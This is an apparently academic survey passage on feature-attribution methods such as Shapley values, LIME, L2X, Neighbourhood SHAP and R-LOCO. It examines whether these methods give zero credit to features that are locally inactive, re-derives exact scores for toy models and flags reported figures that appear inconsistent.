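They tested LIME, SHAP and L2X, which learns to pick the words that carry the most information about the prediction. They counted an error whenever a method ranked an unselected word above a clearly relevant one. The table gives three measures: how often an unselected word ranked first, how often a review had at least one error, and how many unselected words on average ranked above a clearly relevant one.

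| Aspect | Method | Unselected word first | At least one error | Average number of words ranked too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.24% | 24.39% | 7.02 |
| | SHAP | 4.74% | 16.81% | 1.16 |
| | L2X | 6.58% | 28.85% | 3.54 |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.79% | 32.08% | 12.74 |
| | SHAP | 4.24% | 13.53% | 0.83 |
| | L2X | 12.95% | 31.61% | 4.41 |
| Palate | LIME | 2.92% | 13.93% | 3.48 |
| | SHAP | 2.65% | 9.20% | 9.25 |
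| | L2X | 12.77% | 29.83% | 3.70 |

SHAP made errors on the fewest reviews for all three aspects. In one palate review, the only clearly relevant word was "gorgeous", but LIME and SHAP both ranked the unselected words "mouthfeel" and "lacing" as the top two. A human judge might well have approved of that explanation, since both words describe beer.

One of the table's figures for SHAP on palate reviews can't be right as printed. SHAP made an error in 9.20% of these reviews, so the number of words ranked too high was zero in the other 90.80%. An average of 9.25 such words per review would then require a standard deviation of at least 29, but Camburu and colleagues report 9.70.

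The results for L2X surprised them, because it was the only one of the three designed to select words. They suspect its main handicap is that the user must specify in advance how many words to select. They used the average number human annotators had highlighted, which was 23, 18 or 13 depending on the aspect.

### Whether the unselected words are null players

Camburu and colleagues prove only that removing all of the unselected words at once leaves the prediction unchanged. This is a much weaker condition than the null-player axiom requires, yet they say that these words make zero contribution.

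A word is a null player only if adding it leaves the payoff unchanged for every group of other words, including groups that lack the selected ones. Suppose a review contains both "gorgeous" and "great", and the generator selects only "gorgeous". Without "gorgeous", the generator may select "great" instead. In that case "great" has an exact Shapley value above zero, as "good" did in the film review where the model's rule had used only "nice".

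The condition doesn't even guarantee that each unselected word is inactive on its own. For example, a generator could select "good" if the text contains both "not" and "never" or neither, and select nothing otherwise. A review with all three words passes the filter, because the generator selects "good" both from the full text and from "good" alone. But deleting only "not" changes the prediction. There is no evidence that the beer networks behave like this, but the filter would not detect it if they did.

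The most we can say about the unselected words is therefore that they are inactive in that review. Some of the errors in the table may be sampling noise, which is likely to matter in texts of more than a hundred words, and others may be credit the words would also get from exact Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues couldn't separate these two causes by calculating exact values, because a review of 100 words has $2^{100}$ groups. They say that LIME and SHAP are designed to give a different type of explanation from the one the test checks, so a failure doesn't show that either method doesn't do what it was designed to do.

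Oana-Maria Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, states the claim more cautiously, saying that one expects such a network to give insight into its own decisions. It includes an example of a network that doesn't always select a sufficient set of words.

### Image patches that are null in every group

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, came closer to a true null player by building the feature themselves. They started with an image of random noise and a network trained to classify photographs. They kept the network fixed and adjusted the pixels of two patches together. The first patch had to activate a chosen class, A, and the second had to activate another class, B, without affecting the output for A.

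With two patches as the players, the second patch has only two groups to join, the empty one and the one that contains the first patch. The optimisation penalised any effect on class A in either case:

$$\bigl(\Phi_A(\text{both})-\Phi_A(\text{first only})\bigr)^2+\bigl(\Phi_A(\text{second only})-\Phi_A(\text{neither})\bigr)^2,$$

where $\Phi_A$ is the network's output for class A. If both terms reach zero, the second patch is a null player for A in this game, although it is far from blank.

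Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 such images and measured how much credit for class A each method gave to the null patch. In another test, two patches activated the same class, and either patch alone was enough to do so. They calculated the correlation between the two patches' credit. A higher correlation meant that a method tended to credit both.

| Method | How it works | Credit to the null patch (lower is better) | Correlation between redundant patches (higher is better) |
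|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | finds a small region that preserves the output | 0.047 | −0.680 |
| GradCAM | combines activations and gradients in a deep layer | 0.135 | 0.243 |
| IBA | adds noise to hidden features and keeps the informative ones | 0.211 | −0.223 |
| GradCAM++ | variant of GradCAM | 0.452 | −0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | averages gradients between a baseline and the input | 0.534 | 0.212 |
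| Guided Backpropagation | passes back a modified gradient | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | takes the slope at the input | 0.835 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | combines gradients and biases from all layers | 1.00 | −0.130 |
| DeepSHAP | approximates Shapley values by backpropagation | 1.03 | 0.221 |

The null-patch numbers make more sense as the null patch's credit divided by the active patch's credit than as a share of all the credit, which is how they describe the measure. If it were a share, FullGrad's 1.00 would leave no credit for the patch that drives the output, yet they comment that FullGrad and DeepSHAP seem to treat every feature as important.

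DeepSHAP, the only method in the test based on Shapley values, did worst. Khakzar and colleagues blame the backpropagation it uses as a shortcut, since other gradient methods also did badly. Their explanation is plausible, because exact Shapley values for the two patches would give the null patch zero. The result is weak evidence about Kernel SHAP and LIME, which they didn't test.

The guarantee is also weaker than they claim. An optimiser only makes the two penalty terms small, and they acknowledge that the terms were difficult to balance. The patch is null as a whole, but its individual pixels may not be. If one pixel raises the output for A and another lowers it by the same amount, a method that scores pixels can reasonably credit both. The patch is also null only against the noise image, so it may have an effect under a method that uses a different baseline.

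The test with redundant patches matters more for the dispute over locally inactive features. Either patch is enough, so removing only one leaves the output unchanged, which makes each patch locally inactive. Khakzar and colleagues nevertheless want a method to credit both equally. A rule that gave zero to every inactive feature would credit neither, as with the function "$X_1$ or $X_2$" at $(1,1)$. Extremal Perturbation was best at avoiding the null patch but tended to credit only one of the redundant patches, because it looks for the smallest sufficient region. Guided Backpropagation scored best on redundant patches, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against praising it for that, since it also credited the null patch.

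### The scored tests of Amoukou and Brunel

Amoukou and Brunel tested locally inactive features directly, in models where they knew which features were active at each input. One was the two-regime model. The second has ten features, and its output is

$$X_1+X_2^2+\sqrt{|X_3|}\ \text{ if } X_{10}\le0,\qquad X_4+X_5^2+\sqrt{|X_6|}\ \text{ if } X_{10}>0.$$

The third also has ten features and is the sum of two products. The first product is $3\sqrt3\,X_1X_2$ or $\sqrt3\,X_4X_5$, depending on the sign of $X_3$, and the second is $3X_6X_7$ or $X_9X_{10}$, depending on the sign of $X_8$.

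They left out the switches and ranked the other features by the absolute size of their scores. For an input with $k$ active features, they counted how many of those features ranked in the top $k$. They computed the Shapley values with the exact explainer in the SHAP library and ran LIME with its default settings. They also tested global LOCO, which gives every input the same ranking, and their own method, R-LOCO, which applies LOCO within groups of similar inputs. The table gives the share of active features each method found, averaged over 50 runs.

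| Model | Shapley values | LIME | Global LOCO | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-regime | 41% | 53% | 50% | 97% |
| Squares and roots | 30% | 43% | 50% | 86% |
| Products | 44% | 44% | 50% | 67% |

Amoukou and Brunel conclude that the two local methods do about as badly as a global one. They write that these methods found 30% to 66% of the active features, but the highest figure in their table is 53%.

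They also measured how much credit went to features that should have had none, after scaling each input's absolute scores to add up to 1. In the two-regime model, such a feature received 0.12 on average from both Shapley values and LIME, and 0.02 from R-LOCO. This measure is closer to their criterion than the ranking is, because a ranking can be perfect even if every inactive feature gets some credit, as long as the active ones get more.

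### Checking the scores against the exact formulas

The exact formulas predict a much better result for Shapley values than 41%. Amoukou and Brunel don't make this comparison, but for the two-regime model it takes only a few lines. An active feature scores $3x_i/4$ and an inactive one $x_i/4$. The top two places among $X_1$ to $X_4$ go to both active features at 33 inputs in 54, to one of them at 20 in 54, and to neither at 1 in 54. The expected share of active features found is therefore

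$$\frac{2\times33+1\times20}{2\times54}=\frac{43}{54}\approx80\%.$$

The same approach works for the other two models. In the model with squares and roots, each feature's score is again three-quarters or one-quarter of its contribution relative to the mean. In the model with products, each active feature gets 5/12 of its product, and each inactive feature gets 1/12 of the product that would apply if the switch were flipped. Integrating numerically over all inputs gives approximate scores for both models. Random guessing among the features other than the switches is a further comparison.

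| Model | Active features among those ranked | Random ranking | Shapley values, reported | Shapley values, from the exact formulas | R-LOCO, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-regime | 2 of 5 | 40% | 41% | 80% | 97% |
| Squares and roots | 3 of 9 | 33% | 30% | about 75% | 86% |
| Products | 4 of 8 | 50% | 44% | about 74% | 67% |

All three reported figures for Shapley values are close to or slightly below those for random guessing. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and several obvious explanations don't account for it.

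The ranking can't have included the switch by mistake. In the two-regime model, the switch has a LOCO importance of 1/3, compared with 1/6 for each of $X_1$ to $X_4$, so it would have taken one of the top two places every time and reduced global LOCO's score to 25%. The reported score is 50%. Ranking by signed scores instead of absolute ones would still give about 47%. A small background sample would change some close rankings but could never move $X_5$ above zero, and an error of about 0.03 in each score is too small to halve the result.

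The 53% reported for LIME is easier to explain. LIME's large-sample coefficients put 52% of the weight on the regime that applies and 48% on the other, so an active feature barely outscores an inactive one whose value is equally far from the centre. Without sampling noise, this slight advantage would be enough to find 69% of the active features. Noise from using 5,000 artificial inputs is about as large as the advantage and lowers the figure to roughly 60%. Equal weights would give 50%, so the reported figure is between 50% and 60%, as the formulas suggest. However, the formulas also imply that Shapley values should do better than LIME in this model, and in the table they do worse.

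Until someone finds the cause of the gap, the table is poor evidence of how often Shapley values misrank features. The derivation doesn't depend on the table, and exact Shapley values still credit $X_3$ at almost every input. With exact Shapley values, R-LOCO would still lead in the first two models, but by much less. In the model with products, exact Shapley values should find more of the active features than R-LOCO did.

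### Features of a language model that are switched off

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP on the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a list of features (32,768 in this case), most of which are zero for any given text. They trained probes, small classifiers that read these features, to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and used SHAP to explain the probes.

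They measured a feature's effect by setting it to zero inside GPT-2 and recording the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. A feature that is already zero in a sentence therefore has a measured effect of exactly zero. This differs from the zero effect of $X_3$, because raising the feature above zero might well change the output. Such a feature resembles the absent features in Lundberg and Lee's missingness condition.

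Exact SHAP values can be nonzero for a feature that is already off, even though switching it off would change nothing. For a linear probe with coefficient $w$, such a feature gets the value $w(0-\mathbb E[X])$, which is negative if $w$ is positive and the feature is sometimes on. This value is reasonable as a comparison with the average sentence but wrong as a prediction of the effect of switching the feature off, though the error is small if the feature is rarely on.

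Xie and Al-Moubayed compared local SHAP scores, calculated for each sentence, with global ones, averaged over 2,000 sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores. They calculated the rank correlation between the size of the scores and the size of the measured effects. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

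| Probe | Features compared | Local SHAP | Global SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| Linear | only those switched on | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Small neural network | all | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Small neural network | only those switched on | 0.077 | 0.371 |

With all the features included, local SHAP did better than global scores in all 100 sentences. When Xie and Al-Moubayed left out the features that were off, global scores did clearly better for the neural probe, and the difference for the linear probe was not statistically significant. Local SHAP had looked better mainly because it reflects which features are on in the sentence, whereas a global score can be high for a feature that is off.

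If a large share of the features in a test have zero effect, a method can score well just by identifying them, even if it ranks the remaining features badly. Results for features with and without an effect should therefore be reported separately.

Local SHAP was still better than global SHAP at predicting the direction of an effect. Among features that were switched on, its correlation with the signed effects was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural one, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for global SHAP. The local correlations are weak, so much of the gap comes from the global correlations being negative.

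Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create a known cause. After they added a phrase with a sentiment word, local SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they deleted a sentiment word, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

SHAP's attributions may be correct despite these low correlations. They explain the probes' outputs, while the measured effects were on GPT-2's choice of next word, and a probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use for that choice. Testing SHAP alone would require switching off the same features in the probe's input and measuring the change in the probe's output.

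## Whether other attribution methods give inactive features zero

A method that gives zero to every locally inactive feature has to give up efficiency, one of the properties that made Shapley values attractive. When a model has only one feature, efficiency alone determines the score, which is why $\max(0,X_1)$ at $x_1=-0.5$ had to get −0.25 even though the function is flat there. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this limit.

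### A limit on complete and linear methods

The analysis covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies efficiency. It is linear, in the sense used here, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of functions of single features. Marginal Shapley values have both properties, and Integrated Gradients has them under mild smoothness conditions.

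The user wants to learn from a score how the output responds when feature $j$ moves within a small neighbourhood of its value at the input, for example whether the output stays flat or rises. The theorem assumes that some of the references lie outside this neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains every model with the given behaviour inside the neighbourhood and a piecewise linear shape outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

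A small example shows how the proof works. Let $X$ be uniform on $[-1,1]$, let the input be $x=0$, and suppose the user asks about the neighbourhood between −0.5 and 0.5. One model returns 0 everywhere. Another returns $x$ inside the neighbourhood and stays constant outside it, at −0.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right. Both models return 0 at the input and have an average of 0, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 0 in both. Changing the flat model outside the neighbourhood can give the feature any other score. For example, if the model falls with a slope of −16 beyond 0.5, its average drops to −1 and the score becomes 1, although the model is still flat inside the neighbourhood.

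For any score, then, there is a flat model and a rising model that both receive it. Linearity carries the argument over to inputs with many features, because it makes the score of a feature in an additive model equal to its score in a model of that feature alone. The theorem states the result as

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity here is the lowest probability, over all flat models, that the user correctly concludes "flat", and sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that the user correctly concludes "rising". Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the score alone does better than guessing in the worst case.

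This limit concerns behaviour near the input, so a non-zero marginal Shapley value, computed exactly, still proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. But a score of zero can't establish that a feature is inactive. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a clinical trials study by Liu and colleagues (2021), which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

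### What the theorem leaves open

A worst case over all models might be rare among trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average over the simple models $ax^n-x$, where $a$ is Gaussian. They claim that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at $x=1$ in more than a quarter of these models. The proof leaves out the average of $X$ over the references, so it holds only if that average is zero. For $n=2$, the signs disagree in 31% of models when the references are split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, but in about 2% when every reference is 0.8. Both sets of references meet the stated conditions.

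Their experiments are more informative. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and explained 20 test cases per dataset. To find the true local behaviour, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether they could tell from the scores if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and a version of LIME that samples around the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

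The direction test puts SHAP at a disadvantage because it treats a high score as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. That rule is right only half the time even in a linear model with symmetrically distributed features, so a result near chance doesn't show that trained networks resemble the models in the proof. The sensitivity test is fairer because larger slopes tend to produce larger scores in a linear model.

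The theorem doesn't cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, such as the gradient. A locally inactive feature always has a gradient of zero, which no complete and linear method can guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues make the stronger claim that the gradient can perfectly separate sensitive from insensitive models in a small enough neighbourhood. But their proof chooses the size of the neighbourhood after fixing the model. If the neighbourhood is fixed first, a rich class contains a sensitive model that is flat at the input and rises steeply just inside the neighbourhood's edge, so its gradient at the input is also zero.

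The theorem also doesn't rule out querying the model directly. At the worked input of the two-regime model, replacing $x_3$ with other values leaves the output at 0.3. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, enough random queries can detect an effect above a chosen size with any desired probability below one. Without that limit, the queries could miss a narrow spike. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features moving by 5%, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time.

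### Neighbourhood SHAP: references close to the input

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, keep the Shapley formula but give more weight to references that resemble the input. A reference $x^*$ gets the weight

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,x^*)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance, usually Euclidean, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. For each group $S$, the distance covers only the absent features. If the features are independent, as in the two-regime model, a Euclidean distance over all of them gives the same exact scores.

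The formula for $X_3$ keeps its earlier form. Let $q_\sigma$ be the share of the weight on references with $X_6>0$, and let $m_3$ be the weighted average of $X_3$. When the switch is negative,

$$\phi_3=\frac{q_\sigma}{2}\,(x_3-m_3).$$

Both factors shrink as the references move closer to the input. At the worked input $(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.8,\ 0.4,\ -0.3)$, the exact scores are:

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Weight where $X_6>0$ | $X_1$ (active) | $X_3$ (inactive) | $X_6$ (switch) |
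|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary SHAP) | 50% | 0.15 | 0.225 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.081 | 0.092 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.022 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 0.0000 | 0.0005 | −0.02 |

The credit to $X_3$ falls towards zero, but the credit to $X_1$ falls faster, so the inactive feature still outranks the active one at every bandwidth in the table. This happens because the method compares the input with a local average. Nearby references have values of $X_1$ on both sides of 0.2 that average almost exactly 0.2, so $X_1$ explains hardly any difference between the input and its neighbours. The input's value of $X_3$, 0.9, is close to the edge of the data, where most neighbours have lower values, so their average is below 0.9. An active feature in the middle of its range therefore gets almost no credit, however steep its slope.

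A distance that counted only $X_6$ would avoid this problem. With $\sigma=0.2$, it would give 0.198 to $X_1$ and 0.008 to $X_3$. But choosing that distance requires knowing which feature is the switch. For data with many features, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest distances based on random forests, which might help because a forest learns from the model which features matter.

In the paper's motivating example, $X_1$ is a switch. The model returns $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise, both features are standard Gaussians, and $x_2=2$. The exact Shapley value of $X_1$ is 3.75 for every positive $x_1$ and −3.75 for every negative one, regardless of how far $x_1$ is from the boundary at 0. Neighbourhood SHAP gives the switch more credit the closer the input is to the boundary. Local inactivity is then a matter of degree, so a switch like $X_6$ needs no special exemption.

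On real data, Neighbourhood SHAP can reverse the sign of a score. For an unusually warm day in a bike-rental dataset, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive score and Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one at small bandwidths. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that warmer days generally have more rentals (a correlation of 0.47), but not among days of similar warmth (−0.08). A correlation of −0.08 is weak support for a negative score. They also built a deliberately deceptive model on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. The model relied on race for realistic inputs and on an unrelated column for unrealistic ones. Ordinary SHAP gave some credit to the unrelated column. Neighbourhood SHAP gave race a larger share because its mixtures of input and reference look more like real cases.

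Closer references do not always reduce inactive features' share of the credit, as another example from the paper shows. The model returns $x_3$ if $x_1$ or $x_2$ exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. At $(1.001,\ 1.001,\ 1.001)$, changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone has no effect. The supplement reports SHAP scores of 0.090, 0.090 and 0.819 for the three features, and Neighbourhood SHAP scores of 0.063, 0.074 and 0.079. The inactive features' share of the total rises from 18% to 63%. This larger share is defensible because lowering both features by just over 0.001 would change the output to 0, but it violates a rule that inactive features must score zero.

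Neighbourhood SHAP requires only modest computation, because a new bandwidth needs new weights but no new model outputs. Its larger drawback is that the weighting makes the estimates less precise. With a distance over all six features and $\sigma=0.5$, a thousand references at the worked input carry as much information as about 19 equally weighted ones. Users also have to choose the distance and the bandwidth. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths instead of relying on one.

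The method still satisfies the Shapley axioms for its new payoff, so $X_5$ gets exactly zero with marginal references. The impossibility theorem still applies if any weight falls outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. But when that weight is tiny, a model that is flat inside the neighbourhood gets a large score only if its slope outside is extremely steep.

### R-LOCO: how much accuracy a feature adds

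Amoukou and Brunel's R-LOCO method gives up both efficiency and linearity. It applies LOCO within clusters of similar cases.

1. Train a model to predict the output from all the features, then train one more model for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For every case in the data, record how much the loss increases when each feature is left out. With six features, this gives six numbers per case.
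3. Cluster the cases by these numbers, so that cases with similar losses end up together.
4. Average the losses within each cluster. Every case in the cluster gets these averages as its scores.

A new input joins the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original feature space. The rule as printed sums the distances to all members instead of averaging them, which favours small clusters.

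For the two-regime model, the exact losses are easy to derive. Suppose $X_6\le0$, so the output is $X_1+X_2$. Without $X_1$, the best guess is $X_2$, and the squared error is $X_1^2$, which averages 1/3. $X_2$ gives the same result. Leaving out $X_3$, $X_4$ or $X_5$ costs nothing, because the output is already known from the others. Without the switch, the best guess is halfway between the two sums, so the squared error is

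$$\tfrac14\,(X_1+X_2-X_3-X_4)^2,$$

which also averages 1/3. If the clusters match the regimes, every input with a negative switch gets the scores $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,0,0,\tfrac13)$.

R-LOCO gives $X_3$ zero because it removes one feature while keeping all the others, including the switch, whereas Shapley values also count groups in which the switch is absent. The zero doesn't come from clustering, since the losses at the worked input are already $(0.04,\ 0.01,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.49)$ before any averaging. Averaging helps when $x_1=0$, where $X_1$ would otherwise get a loss of zero even though it is active.

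Clustering by loss also makes it easier to find the regimes. All six features have the same distribution, so clustering the inputs gives no reason to split on $X_6$ rather than $X_5$. When Amoukou and Brunel fitted a small decision tree to each set of clusters, the tree for R-LOCO's clusters split on $X_6$ near zero, and the tree for the input-based clusters split on $X_5$.

### What the R-LOCO theorem guarantees

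Theorem 4.1 concerns models that are linear within each box. It states that if a cluster lies entirely inside the input's own box, the R-LOCO scores depend only on that box's linear formula.

The proof covers only features that define no boundary. Removing such a feature can't move a case into another box, so the reduced model uses the same local formula. Removing $X_6$ can move a case into another box. Suppose the rule for $X_6>0$ changes from $X_3+X_4$ to $10X_3+X_4$. The model's output stays the same for inputs with negative $X_6$, but the score of $X_6$ for those inputs rises from 1/3 to about 8.6. The theorem as stated is therefore too strong, though it holds for $X_3$.

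This restriction matters more for other kinds of model. In a decision tree, every feature that affects the output defines a boundary, so the proof covers only features that would score zero anyway. In a ReLU network, a feature that is inactive at the input and active elsewhere always helps define a boundary, so the proof never covers it, and it can get credit. For $\max(0,X_1)$, the best guess without $X_1$ is 0.25, so the loss is $0.25^2=1/16$ at every negative $x_1$, although the function is flat there. R-LOCO gives a feature zero when changing it anywhere in its range, with the others fixed, never changes the output, which is a stronger requirement than having no effect near the input.

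Real clusters often contain cases from several regimes. Amoukou and Brunel show that the resulting error is proportional to the share of cases from other regimes. If that share is 10% in the two-regime model, $X_3$ gets 1/30 and $X_1$ falls from 1/3 to 3/10. A cluster that mixes the regimes evenly gives 1/6 to each of $X_1$ to $X_4$, which is the global LOCO result. Clustering errors reduced R-LOCO's accuracy most in the synthetic model with products, where R-LOCO found 67% of the active features with its own clusters and 94% with the true regions.

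### The costs of R-LOCO

All cases in a cluster get the same explanation. At the worked input, $X_1$ and $X_2$ both score 1/3, although $X_1$ contributes twice as much to the output. A case with $x_1=-0.9$ gets the same score for $X_1$ as a case with $x_1=0.9$. The score measures a loss, so it also doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the output. A loan applicant could learn that income mattered for people with similar predictions, but not whether their own income helped or hurt their application.

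Squaring the errors can also prevent the clustering from separating regimes. Amoukou and Brunel give the example $X_2\,\mathrm{sgn}(X_1)$, which returns $X_2$ if $X_1$ is positive and $-X_2$ if it is negative. Leaving out either feature makes the best guess zero, so both losses equal $X_2^2$ in both regimes. This does not affect the scores, since the averages are the same whether or not the regimes are separated, but a user would not discover that the effect of $X_2$ changes direction.

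They propose adding the signed errors to the numbers used for clustering and state that this makes the regimes easy to distinguish, but it doesn't if $X_2$ has a symmetric distribution. The inputs $(-0.5,\ -0.6)$ and $(0.5,\ 0.6)$ belong to different regimes, but both produce an output of 0.6, two squared errors of 0.36 and two signed errors of 0.6. Every case in one regime has a matching case in the other, so no clustering algorithm could separate the regimes by these numbers.

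Redundancy causes a more serious loss of information. If the data contain an exact copy of $X_1$, leaving out either one changes nothing, because the reduced model can use the other. Both score zero even though the output depends on $X_1$. Uncorrelated features also both score zero when either alone is enough to produce the output, as in "$X_1$ or $X_2$" at $(1,1)$.

Most of R-LOCO's computing time goes into training. On California housing data, it took 33.5 seconds to train and 0.03 seconds to explain the test cases, while SHAP took 20.7 seconds in total and LIME 34.7. R-LOCO's memory use peaked at 2.7 GB, compared with less than 10 MB for SHAP. R-LOCO becomes the faster method once a user wants many explanations from the same model. It needs only inputs and outputs, not access to the model itself, but its scores therefore describe the newly trained models, which may differ from the original.

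### The tests on diabetes and housing data

Real data have no list of truly inactive features, so Amoukou and Brunel tested each method's ranking of features by masking. They trained XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, on a diabetes dataset and on California housing data. They set the $k$ features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured the change in prediction error. If a ranking is good, the error should increase a lot when the highest-ranked features are set to zero and only a little when the lowest-ranked ones are.

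R-LOCO did best throughout on the diabetes data. On the housing data, it did best for the top three features and the lowest-ranked ones, but FDT, a regional method from Gabriel Laberge and colleagues (2024), was slightly better when more of the top features were masked. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them within clusters didn't improve on ordinary SHAP for the diabetes data, which suggests that what is clustered matters as well as the averaging.

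Zero is a questionable replacement for a missing feature. In raw housing data, a latitude of zero puts a Californian house on the equator, a case absent from the training data. In standardised data, zero is the average, so masking a feature that is already average changes nothing. The results can be arbitrary, as in the two-regime model, where the switch $X_6$ matters equally whether it is negative or positive, but zero falls in the negative regime. Setting $X_6$ to zero therefore never changes the output when the switch is negative, but changes it by 0.93 on average when the switch is positive.

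The test also resembles what R-LOCO measures, the error added by removing a feature. Shapley values are meant to measure something else, so a worse result on this test doesn't mean they measure it incorrectly. Because the test compares predictions with true outcomes, masking a feature that the model relies on can reduce the error if the model's use of that feature made its predictions worse. Replacing the masked values with draws from similar cases and measuring the change in the model's own output would remove two of these difficulties.

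Masking tests only how a method ranks features. These results therefore support R-LOCO as a way to find features that matter for accuracy on two datasets, but they provide little evidence about whether it gives inactive features zero.

### Regions where explanations agree

Laberge and colleagues find regions differently, using FD-Trees (which Amoukou and Brunel call FDT) to split the input space so that several explanation methods agree within each region. *GRANITE* (2026) puts FD-Trees into a common framework with VINE, REPID and GADGET, three other regional methods that also choose regions to reduce disagreement between explanations.

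For one chosen feature, REPID draws a curve for each case that shows how the output changes as that feature varies and the others stay fixed. It then splits the data until the curves in each region have nearly the same shape as their average. For $X_3$ in the two-regime model, the curves are flat when $X_6\le0$ and have a slope of 1 when $X_6>0$, while the average over all cases has a slope of 1/2. So a single split at $X_6=0$ makes the curves in each region match the shape of their average. VINE clusters such curves instead of splitting the input space, and GADGET extends REPID to several features. *GRANITE* notes that recursive splits have the advantage of producing regions that people can read as rules.

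After the split, one can calculate Shapley values using only references from the input's own region. At the worked input, only $X_1$ and $X_2$ then receive credit. The switch appears in the rule "$X_6\le0$", not in the scores. Compared with R-LOCO, this explanation keeps the signs and the differences between individual cases, and it doesn't use one number for two different roles.

A method that splits the data into regions depends on finding the right splits to give inactive features zero. Suppose the model returns $X_1$ when two switches have the same sign and $X_3$ when they don't. Splitting on one switch leaves both rules equally common in each half, so a tree algorithm that chooses one split at a time measures no improvement from it. Where the switches have the same sign, $X_3$ is inactive, but it still gets credit if the region contains reference points with opposite signs, in proportion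 to their share.

Splitting to remove interactions also leaves some inactive features with credit. The model $\max(0,X_1)$ has no interactions, so the explanations already agree without a split, and $X_1$ keeps its credit where the function is flat. When methods agree in a region, the choice between them makes no difference there, but the feature may still have no effect on the output near the input.

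### What evidence would decide between the repairs

*On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) identifies an obstacle to any comparison. Researchers generally agree that a local explanation should reflect the model near the input, but not on what this means. The repairs discussed here embody different answers, which become visible on a few small cases:

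| Feature and input | Ordinary Shapley | Neighbourhood SHAP, $\sigma=0.5$ | R-LOCO, correct clusters | Shapley within regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_5$, never used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_3$ at the worked input | 0.225 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ in $\max(0,X_1)$ at −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.014 | 0.0625 | −0.25 |
| Each feature in "$X_1$ or $X_2$" at (1, 1) | 0.125 | below 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The last column applies only if the splits remove all interactions. For the "or" function, such a split produces either the rule "$X_1=1$" or the rule "$X_2=1$", and the output is constant in the region where that rule holds.

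An experiment can show which column is correct only after someone specifies what the scores are for. If the user wants to know what a small change to one feature would do, all four rows should contain zeros. Neighbourhood SHAP comes closest in the table, but it also gives near-zero scores to active features. If the user wants to know which features guarantee the output, both features in the last row need credit, so R-LOCO fails. If the user wants to know why a prediction differs from those for a particular group, the scores should depend on that group, and ordinary Shapley values with deliberately chosen references may need no changes.

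With the purpose fixed, the most useful test would use networks trained on data with planted switches. Researchers could then query the networks directly to confirm which features are inactive at each input. The test should vary the share of cases in each regime, because ordinary Shapley values do worst for uncommon regimes, where R-LOCO also has the fewest cases to cluster. It should report the credit given to inactive features separately from the ranking of active ones. It should also include redundant features, so that a method can't succeed by giving zero too often.

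Researchers could also test whether people interpret these explanations correctly. They could show participants an explanation from one of these methods and ask them to predict what happens when a feature changes, or to explain why two cases received different outputs. A method that performs well on planted switches might still mislead people if they read a regional average as a statement about their own case.

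Both tests should include direct querying in the comparison, with the same number of calls to the model as the other methods. A few queries may answer a question about a single feature at a single input without any attribution, as they do for $X_3$.
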